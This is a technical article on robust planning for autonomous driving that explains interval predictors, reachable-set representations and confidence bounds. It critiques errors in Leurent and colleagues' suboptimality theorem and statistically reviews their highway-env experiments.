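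The search can fail because the predictor is unstable, as with the midpoint centre above. It can also fail for a stable predictor, because a suitable Lyapunov function may exist only outside the family searched. A matrix A(θ) may also be stable for every fixed θ but unstable when θ switches between values, and then no predictor that lets θ vary can keep its bounds finite.

Moving vehicles fail the test because nothing pulls a free-moving object back to a particular position. If its speed is uncertain by 0.1 metres per second, its position is uncertain by 2 metres after 20 seconds. The obstacle task in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems* has dynamics of this kind, so it doesn't satisfy that paper's stability condition. A planner with a short horizon can tolerate this steady growth, but not the exponential growth of the direct predictor.

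In that paper, Leurent and colleagues use a simpler matrix inequality to bound the width of the box by a constant times the width of the disturbance range. They note that the inequality is hard to check in advance, because it applies to the matrices the algorithm will estimate and not to the true system. The bound cannot be right as stated. For example, if ẋ = −θx with x(0) = 1, θ between 0.9 and 1.1, and no disturbance, the inequality holds and the bound gives a width of zero, but the possible states at t = 1 range from 0.33 to 0.41. In the proof, they assume that a term proportional to the size of the state is at most a multiple of the width of the box, which is false for a narrow box far from zero. A correct bound needs another term, proportional to the parameter uncertainty times the size of the state.

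### Putting traffic into linear form

The predictor needs equations that are linear in the state, and the 2019 paper obtains them for a driver who follows another car. Let x and v be the driver's position and speed, and x_f and v_f those of the car in front. The driver accelerates at

v̇ = θ₁(v₀ − v) + θ₂(v_f − v) + θ₃(x_f − x − d₀ − vT),

where v₀ is the speed limit, d₀ the distance to keep in a traffic jam and T the time gap. The θ₂ term applies only if the car in front is slower, and the θ₃ term only if the gap is shorter than d₀ + vT. Suppose the driver is at 20 metres per second with a limit of 25, the car in front is at 15, and the gap is 10 metres too short. With θ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), the acceleration is 1 − 2.5 − 1 = −2.5 metres per second squared. If θ₂ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, it would be between −3.5 and −1.5.

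For fixed θ this equation is linear in the positions and speeds, so θ only changes the entries of A. Leurent and colleagues handle the on-off terms by setting θ₂ or θ₃ to 0 when its term is inactive, but a wide box may contain both states where the term is active and states where it is not. Extending the parameter's range down to 0 would cover both cases, since the predictor allows the parameter to change at any time.

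Steering takes more simplification. Let y be the distance from the lane centre and ψ the angle between the car's heading and the lane. For small angles,

ẏ = vψ and ψ̇ = −(θ₄θ₅/v)y − θ₅ψ.

The eigenvalues are real and distinct only if θ₅ > 4θ₄, so Leurent and colleagues restrict the parameter set to keep them real. This excludes drivers who weave from side to side around the lane centre. The speed v also appears in the matrix, and they treat it as another uncertain parameter, with limits from the car-following predictor. Bounding the entries v and θ₄θ₅/v separately loses another correlation. With θ₄θ₅ = 5 and v between 20 and 30, the product of the two entries is always 5, but the separate ranges allow products from 3.3 to 7.5.

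The change of coordinates also adds width. If the heading is known exactly and the lateral position to within 0.5 metres, converting this box to eigenvector coordinates and straight back gives ±1.12 metres when θ₄ = 1 and θ₅ = 5, before any time has passed. The added width does not compound, because the predictor stays in the new coordinates and converts back only to report a box. If the initial state is known exactly, the conversion adds no width at the start.

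Linearisation is more serious, because it can invalidate the enclosure. The car-following equations set a car's speed along its lane to its full speed v, but the true value is v cos ψ. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second at an angle of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) to its lane, the linear model predicts 20 metres of progress in two seconds, but the car advances only 17.6 metres if the angle stays the same. A box extending 2 metres either side of the prediction would miss the car. The guarantee therefore covers the linear model, and it extends to the original equations only if d includes a bound on the linearisation error. At this speed, and for angles of up to 0.5 radians, that bound would add a disturbance of up to 1.2 metres per second to the forward speed. The 2019 paper leaves this term out.

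### Other shapes

A box can't represent a tilted set, and other shapes can avoid this loss. A *zonotope* starts from a centre c and adds a limited amount of each of several vectors gᵢ, called generators:

{ c + Σ αᵢgᵢ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1 }.

The diagonal segment that the robot in the previous section could reach after one step is a zonotope with centre (1, 1) and the single generator (0.2, 0.2). Multiplying a zonotope by a known matrix only requires multiplying its centre and generators, so a rotating square stays the same size. To add a disturbance set, a program appends that set's generators to the list. This makes the list longer at every step, and shortening it reintroduces some over-approximation.

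Polytopes can represent any convex set with flat sides, but Althoff and colleagues warn that adding two of them takes a lot of computation. They can also take much more storage than boxes. A box for the six-vehicle junction takes 48 numbers to store. The same box takes 600 numbers as a zonotope, 1,200 as a polytope described by its faces, and about 400 million as a polytope described by its corners.

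All these shapes are convex, but reachable sets often aren't. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, illustrate this with a car whose turning rate is unknown but constant. Suppose the car drives for one second at 1 metre per second and turns at up to 90 degrees per second in either direction. Its possible end points form an arc from 0.64 metres ahead and 0.64 metres to the left, through 1 metre straight ahead, to the mirror image on the right. Any convex set that contains both ends of the arc also contains the point 0.64 metres straight ahead, where the car can't be at the end of that second.

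A *Taylor model* describes such a curved set with a polynomial in the unknowns plus a small interval for the error. For ẋ = −θx with x(0) = 1 and θ = 1 + s, where s is between −0.5 and 0.5, the state at t = 1 is

0.368 × (1 − s + s²/2), within ±0.013.

This gives a range of 0.217 to 0.610, compared with the true 0.223 to 0.607. The polynomial also maps each θ to a state, so later steps can keep using the same θ. However, it can have many terms. With five other vehicles and five unknown parameters for each, a degree-3 polynomial has 3,276 coefficients per state variable.

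*Polynomial zonotopes* combine the two ideas by allowing products and powers of the factors αᵢ. Huang and colleagues label every factor so that a program can identify the factors two sets share. In one of their examples, they add a square to a rotated and stretched copy of itself. The exact sum, which uses the same point in both, has an area of 20, but treating the two as unrelated gives an area of 28. Labels also let the method distinguish a fixed parameter, which keeps its label, from one that varies and needs a new label at every step.

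| Shape | Tightness | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | Loses all correlation between variables | Lowest |
| Zonotope | Exact for known linear dynamics until the program shortens the list | Low, but the list of generators grows |
| Polytope | Can represent any flat-sided convex set | High, especially for adding sets |
| Taylor model or polynomial zonotope | Can follow curved sets and keep track of fixed parameters | High, and grows quickly with the number of unknowns |

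Leurent, Efimov and Maillard chose intervals over zonotopes because intervals are simple to implement and fast to compute. Speed matters because the tree planner makes 100 expansions per decision, which require 300 boxes. The lowest reward is also much easier to find in a box than in a curved set. A compromise is to propagate a tighter shape and enclose it in a box only to compute the reward, so that the precision lost by boxing doesn't carry over to the next step.

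### Reachable sets from data

The methods above start from known equations with a few unknown parameters. *Data-driven reachability* starts from recorded states and inputs. In *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026) consider linear systems with entirely unknown matrices and noise within known limits. They keep every model that could have produced the data. For example, suppose x_{k+1} = φx_k + w, with w between −0.05 and 0.05. If x goes from 1 to 0.80, φ must be between 0.75 and 0.85. If x then goes from 0.80 to 0.66, φ must also be between about 0.76 and 0.89, which narrows the range to about 0.76 to 0.85.

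With many variables, the method computes a set of matrices that contains all the models consistent with the data, and intersects it with new sets as more data arrive. The recorded states and inputs must vary enough to determine every column of the matrices. Unlike a confidence region, this set is certain to contain the true model if the system is linear and the noise limits are correct.

To predict one step ahead, the program multiplies this set of matrices by the current set of states. Earlier methods use zonotopes, which can't represent the product exactly, so each multiplication enlarges the enclosure. Zhang and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes with added constraints on the factors, for which the product has an exact formula. They extend this to polynomial dynamics by multiplying sets to form the powers and products in the equations.

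Zhang and colleagues stress that "exact" here refers only to these operations. If the data leave a wide range of models, the predicted set will be wide. Repeated multiplication also makes the description grow very quickly. With ten generators for the models and ten for the states, one multiplication produces 120 generators, two produce 1,330 and three produce 14,640, unless some can be merged. Zhang and colleagues therefore include a step in their experiments that shrinks the description, which brings back some over-approximation.

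In a test with two state variables and known polynomial dynamics, all 500 simulated trajectories stayed inside the computed sets and several touched the boundary, which suggests that the sets were tight. The data-driven sets were visibly smaller than those of the earlier interval-based method, but they took much longer to compute. For a linear system with five variables, one step took 0.022 seconds, compared with 0.006 for the earlier method. For the polynomial system, one step took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.0045. At 2 seconds per set, computing the 300 sets for one decision of the tree planner would take ten minutes.

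## Where the approximation error comes from and how large it can be

Even the tightest boxes leave the surrogate below the worst-case value. Leurent and colleagues list three approximations behind this gap. The predictor treats a fixed parameter as if it could change over time, the surrogate takes the worst state separately at each time, and the box contains states that the system can't reach.

### Three losses in four steps

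A point starts at x = 0 and moves by θ at each of four steps, where θ is either −1 or +1. It earns an undiscounted reward of 1 per step, except when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = −3 or x₄ = 1, where the reward is 0. Here xₜ is the position at time t.

| Calculation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst fixed θ (here −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Worst θ that may change at every step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
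| Worst reachable state at each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst state in the box at each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed θ, the point moves steadily left or right and reaches one zero either way. If θ can change, the point can step right and then back, reaching two zeros. No path reaches three, because getting to −3 takes three steps to the left, which avoids the zeros at steps 1 and 2. Taking the minimum separately at each time still counts all three. No path can reach the last zero, since x is always even after four steps, but the box from −4 to 4 includes it.

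Each loss is 1 here, but that depends on the order in which we introduce them. If θ stays fixed and only the minima are separate, x₂ can only be −2 or 2, and the total is 2. The boxes around these states are the same as before, so boxing them reduces the total to 0. A predictor that kept θ fixed would therefore gain nothing in this example if it still reported boxes. Splitting Θ into its two values removes all three losses, because each box then contains a single point.

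In general, the approximation error can be nearly as large as the return itself. Suppose there are 20 possible parameter values and 20 steps, and each parameter value gives a reward of 0 at a different step and 1 at all the others. The return is 19 for every parameter value, so the true worst case is 19, but the sum of the separate minima is 0. Any useful bound on the error therefore needs further assumptions. Leurent and colleagues assume that data will narrow the parameter set, that a narrow parameter set gives narrow boxes, and that the reward varies little inside a narrow box.

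### From measurements to a parameter set

The first step is to estimate θ. The 2020 analysis writes the system's matrix as A(θ) = A + Σ θᵢφᵢ, where A and the matrices φᵢ are known. At each sample, the planner observes the state xₙ and a noisy measurement of its rate of change. After it subtracts the known terms, what remains is a linear regression,

yₙ = Φₙθ + ηₙ,

where the columns of Φₙ are φ₁xₙ, φ₂xₙ and so on, and ηₙ is noise. In the obstacle task, for instance, the unknowns are two friction coefficients, one for each direction of travel. The robot's acceleration along x, minus the force it commanded, is −θₓvₓ plus noise. A fast robot therefore learns a lot about friction, and a stationary one learns nothing.

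The planner picks the estimate θ_N that minimises the squared errors, weighted by the noise covariance W, plus a small penalty λ‖θ‖² that keeps the solution well defined:

θ_N = G_N⁻¹ Σ ΦₙᵀW⁻¹yₙ, with G_N = Σ ΦₙᵀW⁻¹Φₙ + λI.

The matrix G_N measures how much information the data contain about each combination of parameters. Leurent and colleagues adapt a 2011 theorem by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

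√[(θ − θ_N)ᵀ G_N (θ − θ_N)] ≤ β_N, where β_N = √(2 ln[√(det G_N / det λI) / δ]) + S√(λd).

Here d is the number of parameters and S is a known limit on the size of each. The parameters that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate. Its longest half-axis is β_N/√λmin, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of G_N, so the least informative direction determines how far off the estimate can be. Leurent states the underlying bound for all sample sizes at once, so the planner can update the set after every measurement without exceeding the allowed failure probability.

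Suppose the robot takes 100 measurements while moving at 1 metre per second along x and 0.1 along y. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and λ = 1, S = 1 and δ = 0.1. The diagonal entries of G_N are then 10,001 and 101, and β_N is about 5.7. These values give the friction along x to within ±0.057, but the friction along y only to within ±0.57, which barely narrows down a number between 0 and 1.

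The interval predictor needs a polytope, so the 2020 paper encloses the ellipsoid in a cube. In this example, the cube needs a half-width of 0.57, but the printed formula, √(β_N/λmax), gives 0.024 because it uses the largest eigenvalue and the square root of β_N. With normally distributed noise, a cube of that size would contain the true parameters in about one run in five. Leurent's thesis gives a tighter polytope that uses the right eigenvalue in each direction, but it also uses √β_N where the theorem requires β_N, which makes the polytope too narrow by a factor of 2.4 here. These errors may only be misprints, and both are easy to correct. But an implementation that followed either formula would lose the stated guarantee, which requires the polytope to contain every parameter in the confidence set.

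The theorem also assumes that the noise averages zero, is independent from one sample to the next and has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The planner itself doesn't need this assumption. A steady headwind that slows the robot by 0.1 metres per second squared violates the zero-average condition. At a constant speed of 1 metre per second, the wind is indistinguishable from extra friction, so the estimate of θₓ comes out 0.1 too high and the interval of ±0.057 misses the true value. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The predictor allows any disturbance within its limits, including this wind, but it would start from the wrong parameter set.

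In their companion paper on interval predictive control, Leurent and colleagues assume only that the noise is bounded. For the same robot, with the speed along x as the only state variable, exact measurements and a disturbance of at most 0.1, their error bound is 0.2, which covers the headwind. The bound doesn't shrink as data accumulate, although the planner can still narrow the set by intersecting it with earlier ones.

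### From the parameter set to lost return

The next step of the analysis is to bound how much return a wide box can cost. As long as every box contains the true state,

V(π) − V̂^r(π) ≤ Σ γᵗ [highest reward in the box at time t − lowest reward in the box at time t].

The worst-case value V^r is between V̂^r and V, so the right side also bounds the approximation gap. A planner can compute this bound for any plan without assuming anything about the shape of the reward or the stability of the system. For the direct plan of the robot with uncertain wheels that drives past an obstacle in two steps, the surrogate is 0.595 and the highest rewards in the boxes add up to 1.493. The gap is therefore at most 0.90, and is actually 0.52.

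Leurent and colleagues add two conditions to describe how the gap shrinks as data arrive. First, the reward must be *Lipschitz*, meaning it changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance in the state space. The spread of rewards in a box is then at most L times the box's width. The second is a stability condition, which requires that from some sample onwards, a single quadratic measure of the state's size shrinks under every matrix the algorithm estimates, apart from the effect of disturbances.

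Under these conditions, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ

V(a*) − V̂^r(a_K) ≤ Δ_ω + O(β_N²/λmin) + O(K^(−log(1/γ)/log κ)).

Here a* is the best plan for the true system and a_K is the plan the tree search selects after K expansions. The left side is the gap between the best achievable return and the return certified for a_K. Since a_K returns at least its certified value, the right side also limits how much return the car loses by following a_K instead of a*. Both plans use controllers from the same finite list, so the bound doesn't include any return lost because other controls are unavailable.

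The middle term is the estimation error, which falls as informative data accumulate. The last term is the planning error from the section on tree search, which goes to zero with enough computation.

The disturbance term Δ_ω remains even if the planner knows θ exactly and has unlimited time to plan, because it equals a constant times the discounted sum of the disturbance widths. If disturbances alone keep the box 0.2 metres wide, the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, and γ = 0.9, the term can reach 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while returns are at most 10. The term includes both kinds of conservatism, since part of it comes from guarding against the worst disturbance when the typical one is milder, and part from taking separate minima over boxes that the disturbances have widened.

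The O-notation omits constants that depend on the system, so the theorem gives a rate of improvement but not the size of the error after, for example, 100 samples. The computable sum above is more useful for judging that size.

Free-moving vehicles don't meet the stability condition, but discounting could keep the error bounded even as their boxes grow steadily. If the box widens by 0.01 metres per step and the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the error in the discounted return is at most 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ)², which is 0.9 when γ = 0.9. The published theorem doesn't cover this case, but extending it to slowly growing boxes looks feasible.

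### The error in the width lemma

The estimation term rests on a lemma, the incorrect width bound mentioned in the previous section. In full, it bounds the width by

(C₀ + a correction that shrinks with data) × (width of the disturbance range),

where C₀ is a constant. The lemma's statement gives the correction as O(β_N/√λmin), but its proof ends with O(β_N²/λmin), and the theorem uses the second form. In either form, the correction multiplies the disturbance width, so without disturbances the lemma predicts boxes of zero width.

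Take the earlier counterexample, ẋ = −θx with x(0) = 1 and no disturbance, but let θ lie anywhere between 1 and 2. At time t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the state is 0.5 if θ = 1 and 0.25 if θ = 2, so the true width is 0.25. (The improved predictor, centred at −1.5, gives 0.29.)

The mistake is in one inequality. Let L and U be the lower and upper bounds on the state from now on, and let w = U − L be the width. Subtracting the predictor's two equations gives

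ẇ = A_N w + |ΔA|(U⁺ + L⁻) + |D| × (disturbance width),

where |ΔA| measures the uncertainty in the matrix and D describes how disturbances enter the system. The proof claims that U⁺ + L⁻ is at most 2w. If the interval contains zero, this is true, because U⁺ + L⁻ then equals U − L. If L is positive, however, U⁺ + L⁻ equals U. In the example, U is initially 1 while the width is 0. The proof correctly notes that w is at most U⁺ + L⁻ and then draws the reverse conclusion.

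The repair is short. For any state x inside the interval, U⁺ + L⁻ ≤ |x| + w. Substituting this gives

ẇ ≤ (A_N + |ΔA|)w + |ΔA||x| + |D| × (disturbance width).

The middle term is missing from the lemma. If A_N + |ΔA| is stable and the state stays bounded, the width is at most C × (parameter error × largest state + disturbance width), where C is a constant.

The width is therefore first order in the parameter error. In the example, if θ lies within ε of a central value θ̂, the exact width at time t is

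e^(−(θ̂ − ε)t) − e^(−(θ̂ + ε)t) ≈ 2εt·e^(−θ̂t).

With θ̂ = 1.5 and t = ln 2, the interval's width is 0.25 for ε = 0.5, 0.0245 for ε = 0.05 and 0.00245 for ε = 0.005. Each tenfold reduction in ε makes the interval about ten times narrower. It would become a hundred times narrower if the width were second order in ε, as the theorem's estimation term implies.

The confidence set allows a parameter error of up to β_N/√λmin, so the estimation term should be O(β_N/√λmin) instead of O(β_N²/λmin). The squared rate appears in *Robust Estimation, Prediction and Control with Linear Dynamics and Generic Costs* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Leurent and colleagues, and remains in the final conference version. Leurent's thesis, defended in October 2020, repeats both the rate and the false inequality. The NeurIPS referees didn't mention the problem, and one wrote that they had been unable to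 check all the mathematical details.

The planner still converges, but more slowly. The table continues the friction example, with the same speeds and noise throughout.

| Samples | β_N | Corrected rate, β_N/√λmin | Published rate, β_N²/λmin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 0.067 | 0.0044 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5 | 0.0075 | 0.000056 |

β_N grows only with the square root of a logarithm, while √λmin grows tenfold in each row, so their ratio goes to zero. Cutting the estimation error by a factor of ten takes a little over 100 times as much data. At the published rate, it would take only a little over ten times as much.

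This correction applies to the certified value. The car's actual loss of return may shrink faster. If there are finitely many plans and no disturbances, the planner picks the best plan once the errors are smaller than the margin between the best and second-best plans. It then loses no return, even though the certified value is still too low. The lower bound V̂^r ≤ V^r still holds despite the mistake, because its proof doesn't use the width lemma.

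### What persistent excitation adds

More samples reduce the estimation error only if they are informative. In the car-following model, θ₁ multiplies the difference between the speed limit and the driver's speed. If the driver cruises exactly at the limit, this difference is zero and the data contain no information about θ₁, however many samples we take. With no car in front, θ₂ and θ₃ have no effect either. The smallest eigenvalue of G_N then stays at λ, so the estimation term never shrinks.

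Leurent and colleagues rule this out by assuming *persistent excitation*, which requires the smallest eigenvalue of ΦₙᵀW⁻¹Φₙ to stay above a fixed positive number from some sample onwards. λmin then grows at least in proportion to N, so the published estimation term becomes log(N^(d/2)/δ)/N, and the corrected term is the square root of that. Persistent excitation also makes the stability condition easier to use. The estimated matrices approach the true one, so it is enough for the true system to satisfy the condition.

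A referee objected that relying on this assumption weakened the main result, since such analyses usually prove that the inputs will produce informative data. Leurent and colleagues moved the assumption into a separate corollary, which makes its role clearer but doesn't show when it holds.

In the driving experiment, the condition can't hold as stated, because it requires each individual measurement to provide information about every parameter. Each of the other vehicles has five unknown parameters but only four state variables, so one measurement gives at most four equations for five unknowns, and the smallest eigenvalue is exactly 0. The companion control paper has a more realistic version, which requires only that the measurements over some time window together provide information about every parameter. A robot that drives along x for a while and then along y satisfies the window version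 but not the per-measurement version. The corollary's proof uses only the growth of the sum G_N, so it would also work with the window version.

A cautious planner may still fail to collect such data. The algorithm does not reward informative actions, and Leurent and colleagues reject random exploration because it could cause accidents. If the car always keeps well away from other drivers, it may never observe how they react when it gets close.

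### Why collisions break the Lipschitz condition

Away from obstacles, the reward in the obstacle task changes by at most 1 per metre, but it drops abruptly to 0 at the edge of an obstacle, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The suboptimality theorem therefore doesn't apply to the task that motivates the method, as Leurent and colleagues acknowledge for their obstacle experiment.

With such a reward, a box's collision penalty stays the same as the box narrows, until the box clears the obstacle and the penalty disappears. Suppose the best plan passes an obstacle with 5 centimetres to spare, and disturbances could push the car up to 10 centimetres to either side but rarely do. The average reward at that moment is nearly the full amount, but the surrogate counts the reward as 0 however precisely the planner knows θ. The loss is no longer proportional to the width of the box, so the formula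 for Δ_ω doesn't bound it.

Many of the best plans are like this. Leurent observes in his thesis that a planner rewarded for speed and penalised only for collisions will pass as close to other vehicles as it can, and that a small change in the dynamics can abruptly change the best policy.

Part of the theorem still holds if the planner is compared instead with the best plan that always stays farther from every obstacle than the width of its boxes. That plan's boxes never touch an obstacle, so the Lipschitz bound holds inside them with L = 1. With the corrected estimation term, and if the boxes stay narrow, the planner's certified value approaches that plan's return, up to the disturbance and planning terms. As θ becomes better known, the boxes shrink and plans with less clearance qualify, but the required clearance can't fall below the width that the disturbances alone produce.

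Another option is to smooth the reward. If a reward of 1 falls steadily to 0 over the last half metre before contact, L is 2 per metre. The smoothed reward never exceeds the original, so a lower bound for it is also valid for the original. But if disturbances keep a box 0.2 metres wide, the loss can reach 0.4 per step, or up to 4 in total with γ = 0.9. If the reward falls over the last 10 centimetres instead, L is 10 and the bound on the loss is 2 per step, which is useless because the reward is never more than 1. Leurent also considers penalties for driving too close, but rejects them because the designer would have to tune them for every position and speed of the nearby vehicles. He prefers to penalise only the collision and let the size of the boxes determine the safety distance.

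## The interval method in simulated driving

Leurent tested this idea in *highway-env*, an open-source traffic simulator that he wrote and released in 2018. Other simulators at the time either modelled sensors and vehicle physics in detail or simulated traffic on a large scale, and he wanted one focused on decisions such as when to overtake or give way. Highway-env does not simulate perception, so the planner receives the exact position, speed and heading of every nearby car and knows the road layout.

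### Cars, drivers and rewards

In the standard version, the controlled car chooses one of five actions once per second: move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before. Speeding up or slowing down changes its target speed by 5 metres per second, and low-level controllers handle the throttle and steering. Leurent aims to plan about a dozen decisions ahead, which gives about 244 million possible action sequences.

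The other cars normally follow the *intelligent driver model*, a standard formula from traffic research:

v̇ = a[1 − (v/v₀)ᵏ − (d*/d)²], with d* = d₀ + Tv + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their desired speed, d the gap to the car in front and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The constants a and b set how hard the driver accelerates and brakes, d₀ and T are the minimum distance and time gap, and k is usually 4. Suppose a driver at 20 metres per second wants to drive at 25 and is catching up with a car at 15. With a = 1.5, b = 2, d₀ = 2 and T = 1.5, the driver brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared when the gap is 60 metres and at 5.3 when it is 30.

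A second rule, called MOBIL, governs lane changes. A driver changes lane if the car behind in the new lane won't have to brake too hard and the total gain in acceleration is large enough. This total counts the driver's own gain fully and multiplies the gains or losses of the cars behind by a "politeness" weight. For the robust planning experiments, Leurent and his coauthors replaced the intelligent driver model with a linear car-following law that their interval predictor can handle.

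The reward is the one described earlier for the junction, with a value of 0.5 at any speed below full speed. Leurent rules out negative rewards because a planner facing only penalties could improve its return by crashing early to end the episode. He also leaves out passenger comfort.

### The roundabout tests

Leurent and colleagues presented the first tests of the surrogate at a workshop in December 2018. The car has to enter and cross a roundabout with flowing traffic. In one test, the other drivers' destinations are known but not how they accelerate and steer, and the car plans with intervals. In the other, the drivers' behavior is known but not which exits they will take, and the car uses the robust tree search for a finite set of models. Each planner controlled the car for 100 episodes from random starting situations.

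| Unknown | Planner | Lowest return | Mean return ± standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Oracle | 9.83 | 10.84 ± 0.16 |
| Driving behaviour | Nominal | 1.99 | 9.95 ± 2.38 |
| Driving behaviour | Interval | 7.88 | 10.73 ± 0.61 |
| Routes | Nominal | 2.09 | 8.85 ± 3.53 |
| Routes | Robust tree search | 8.99 | 10.78 ± 0.34 |

The *oracle* plans with the true dynamics. The interval planner's mean return is 1% below the oracle's. Its mean return is also 0.78 above the nominal planner's, a difference of about three standard errors, and its worst episode in this test was better than the nominal planner's. The interval planner still used the direct predictor, with the parameter ranges split into pieces.

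The paper doesn't report collisions, but we can roughly estimate them. If a failed episode has a return of about 2 and every other episode does as well as the oracle, the nominal planner failed in about 10% of episodes with unknown behaviour and 23% with unknown routes. These failure rates would give standard deviations of 2.7 and 3.7, close to the reported ones.

However, the nominal planner is a weak baseline, because it draws one model at random from the ambiguity set and plans as if that model were true. A planner that first fitted a model to the other drivers' observed behaviour would probably fail less often.

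The lowest return in the table, 7.88, is the minimum over 100 random episodes, not the worst-case value V^r. The scenario calculation from the section on sampling gives 95% confidence that at most 3% of such episodes return less than this.

### Two seconds on a highway

The improved predictor made it possible to plan without splitting the ranges. Leurent and colleagues compared the two predictors in 2019 in highway scenes where the car comes up behind a vehicle whose driving style is uncertain. Over a two-second prediction, the direct predictor's box for that vehicle spread across the whole road, so every way past appeared to risk a collision. The improved predictor's box stayed narrow enough for the car to plan an overtaking manoeuvre.

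In another scene, the car cuts in front of the other vehicle. The box then widens both along and across the road, because the other driver's exact reaction is unknown. A separate prediction of the other vehicle, made before planning, would miss this effect.

The team also tried restricting the ambiguity set with a traffic rule. If drivers must keep right, a driver in the middle lane with nothing ahead may stay there or return to the right lane, but has no reason to move left. Under this rule, the planner overtakes only on the left. The rule removes models from Θ, so the boxes shrink, but the guarantee no longer covers a driver who breaks the rule.

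These scenes are demonstrations, with no collision rates or returns reported. They show that the direct predictor's intervals, which also grew in the earlier one-variable example, grow enough here to prevent ordinary manoeuvres.

### Obstacles and an intersection

In 2020, Leurent and colleagues tested the complete method, including parameter learning during the episode, on two tasks. The first is the obstacle task with unknown friction. In the second, the car approaches an intersection on a fixed path and controls only its speed. It does not know the other drivers' behaviour parameters or their routes.

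The robust planner keeps a separate model for each possible route and uses intervals for the behaviour parameters within each model. It scores a plan by its lowest pessimistic return across the routes. The planner can drop a route when a new measurement falls outside what that route's model allows. For example, soon after a car starts to turn, the planner can rule out the model in which the car goes straight on.

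This check requires bounded measurement noise, but the simulated noise is normally distributed and therefore unbounded. If the planner assumed a bound of three standard deviations, its chance of wrongly rejecting the true route over 40 independent readings could be as high as about 10%. Each model allows for uncertainty in the parameters, which makes this error less likely.

The nominal planner in the obstacle task uses the current least-squares estimate of the friction, so it is a stronger competitor than the one in the roundabout tests. The intersection task has two nominal planners, one that is given the true route of every vehicle and one that estimates the routes by choosing those that best predict the movements so far. The team also trained a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that learns the value of each action by trial and error. Each planner drove 100 episodes, one per random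 seed.

| Task | Planner | Collisions | Lowest return | Mean return ± standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacles | Oracle | 0% | 11.6 | 14.2 ± 1.3 |
| Obstacles | Nominal | 4% | 2.8 | 13.8 ± 2.0 |
| Obstacles | Robust | 0% | 10.4 | 13.0 ± 1.5 |
| Obstacles | DQN | 6% | 1.7 | 12.3 ± 2.5 |
| Intersection | Oracle | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 ± 0.5 |
| Intersection | Nominal, routes known | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 ± 1.5 |
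| Intersection | Nominal, routes guessed | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 ± 0.3 |
| Intersection | Robust | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 ± 0.3 |
| Intersection | DQN | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 ± 0.6 |

The DQN also crashed about 900 times during training in the obstacle task and about 1,060 times at the intersection, in 3,000 episodes each. The planners avoid crashing this often in training because they start with the form of the equations and only have to learn a few numbers. The DQN therefore differs from the robust planner in much more than caution, so comparing the two is a poor test of robustness.

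In the obstacle task, the robust planner's caution lowered its mean return to 0.8 below the nominal planner's, a difference of about three standard errors. At the intersection, its mean return was 0.2 below that of the nominal planner that knew the routes, but 0.7 above that of the one that had to guess them. The second comparison is fairer because the robust planner didn't know the routes either.

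The return is a poor measure of safety in the driving task. The planner that guessed the routes crashed in a third of its episodes, yet its mean return was only 14% below the oracle's. A crash near the end of an episode loses few rewards, and the reward function adds no other penalty.

The standard deviations reported for the two nominal planners at the intersection look wrong, and Leurent's thesis repeats them. For the planner that guessed the routes, the lowest return, 2.9 below the mean, accounts for almost all of the reported variance (2.9²/100 ≈ 0.08 out of 0.09). The other 99 episodes would all need to have nearly the same return, even though about a third of them ended in a collision. Perhaps the two standard deviations, 0.3 and 1.5, were swapped. If so, the gap of 0.2 between the robust planner and the nominal planner that knew the routes is nearly five standard errors. With the values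 as printed, the gap is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

### How much a hundred episodes can show

By the same scenario calculation, zero collisions in 100 episodes shows only that the collision rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. To show that it is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 collision-free episodes.

The comparison with the better nominal planners is also weak within each task. If two planners have the same collision rate and there are four collisions in their 200 episodes, all four belong to the same planner about 12% of the time, which is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test. But both tasks had the same result, four collisions against zero. Together they give a p-value of about 0.007, which is fairly good evidence that the robust planner collides less often than a nominal planner in tasks like these.

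The difference between 33% and 0% at the intersection is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The two nominal planners differ only in whether they are given the routes, and having the routes lowered the collision rate from 33% to 4%. Most of the collisions therefore came from planning for a wrong route. A planner that considered every remaining route, but used a single estimate of the behaviour parameters for each, might have avoided most of them without intervals.

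Leurent and colleagues didn't test such a planner. They also didn't test one that knew the routes and used intervals, which would have isolated the intervals' contribution at the intersection. The obstacle task and the roundabout test with known routes come closer, because they involve no uncertainty about routes. Those tests would still have benefited from a comparison with a planner that tested each plan on a few dozen sampled parameter values. If that planner did as well as the interval planner, the intervals would provide a certificate but not better driving.

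### The gap that nobody measured

None of these results measures the approximation gap, V^r − V̂^r. Measuring it would require comparing the surrogate value of a chosen plan with the plan's true worst case, or at least with the lowest return a thorough search could find. The planner already computes the surrogate value at every decision.

The returns in the tables can't replace it. Rewards are at most 1, so with γ = 0.9 a discounted return can't exceed 10, but the oracle's mean return in the obstacle task is 14.2. The table must therefore report a different total from the one the planner maximises, most likely the undiscounted sum of rewards.

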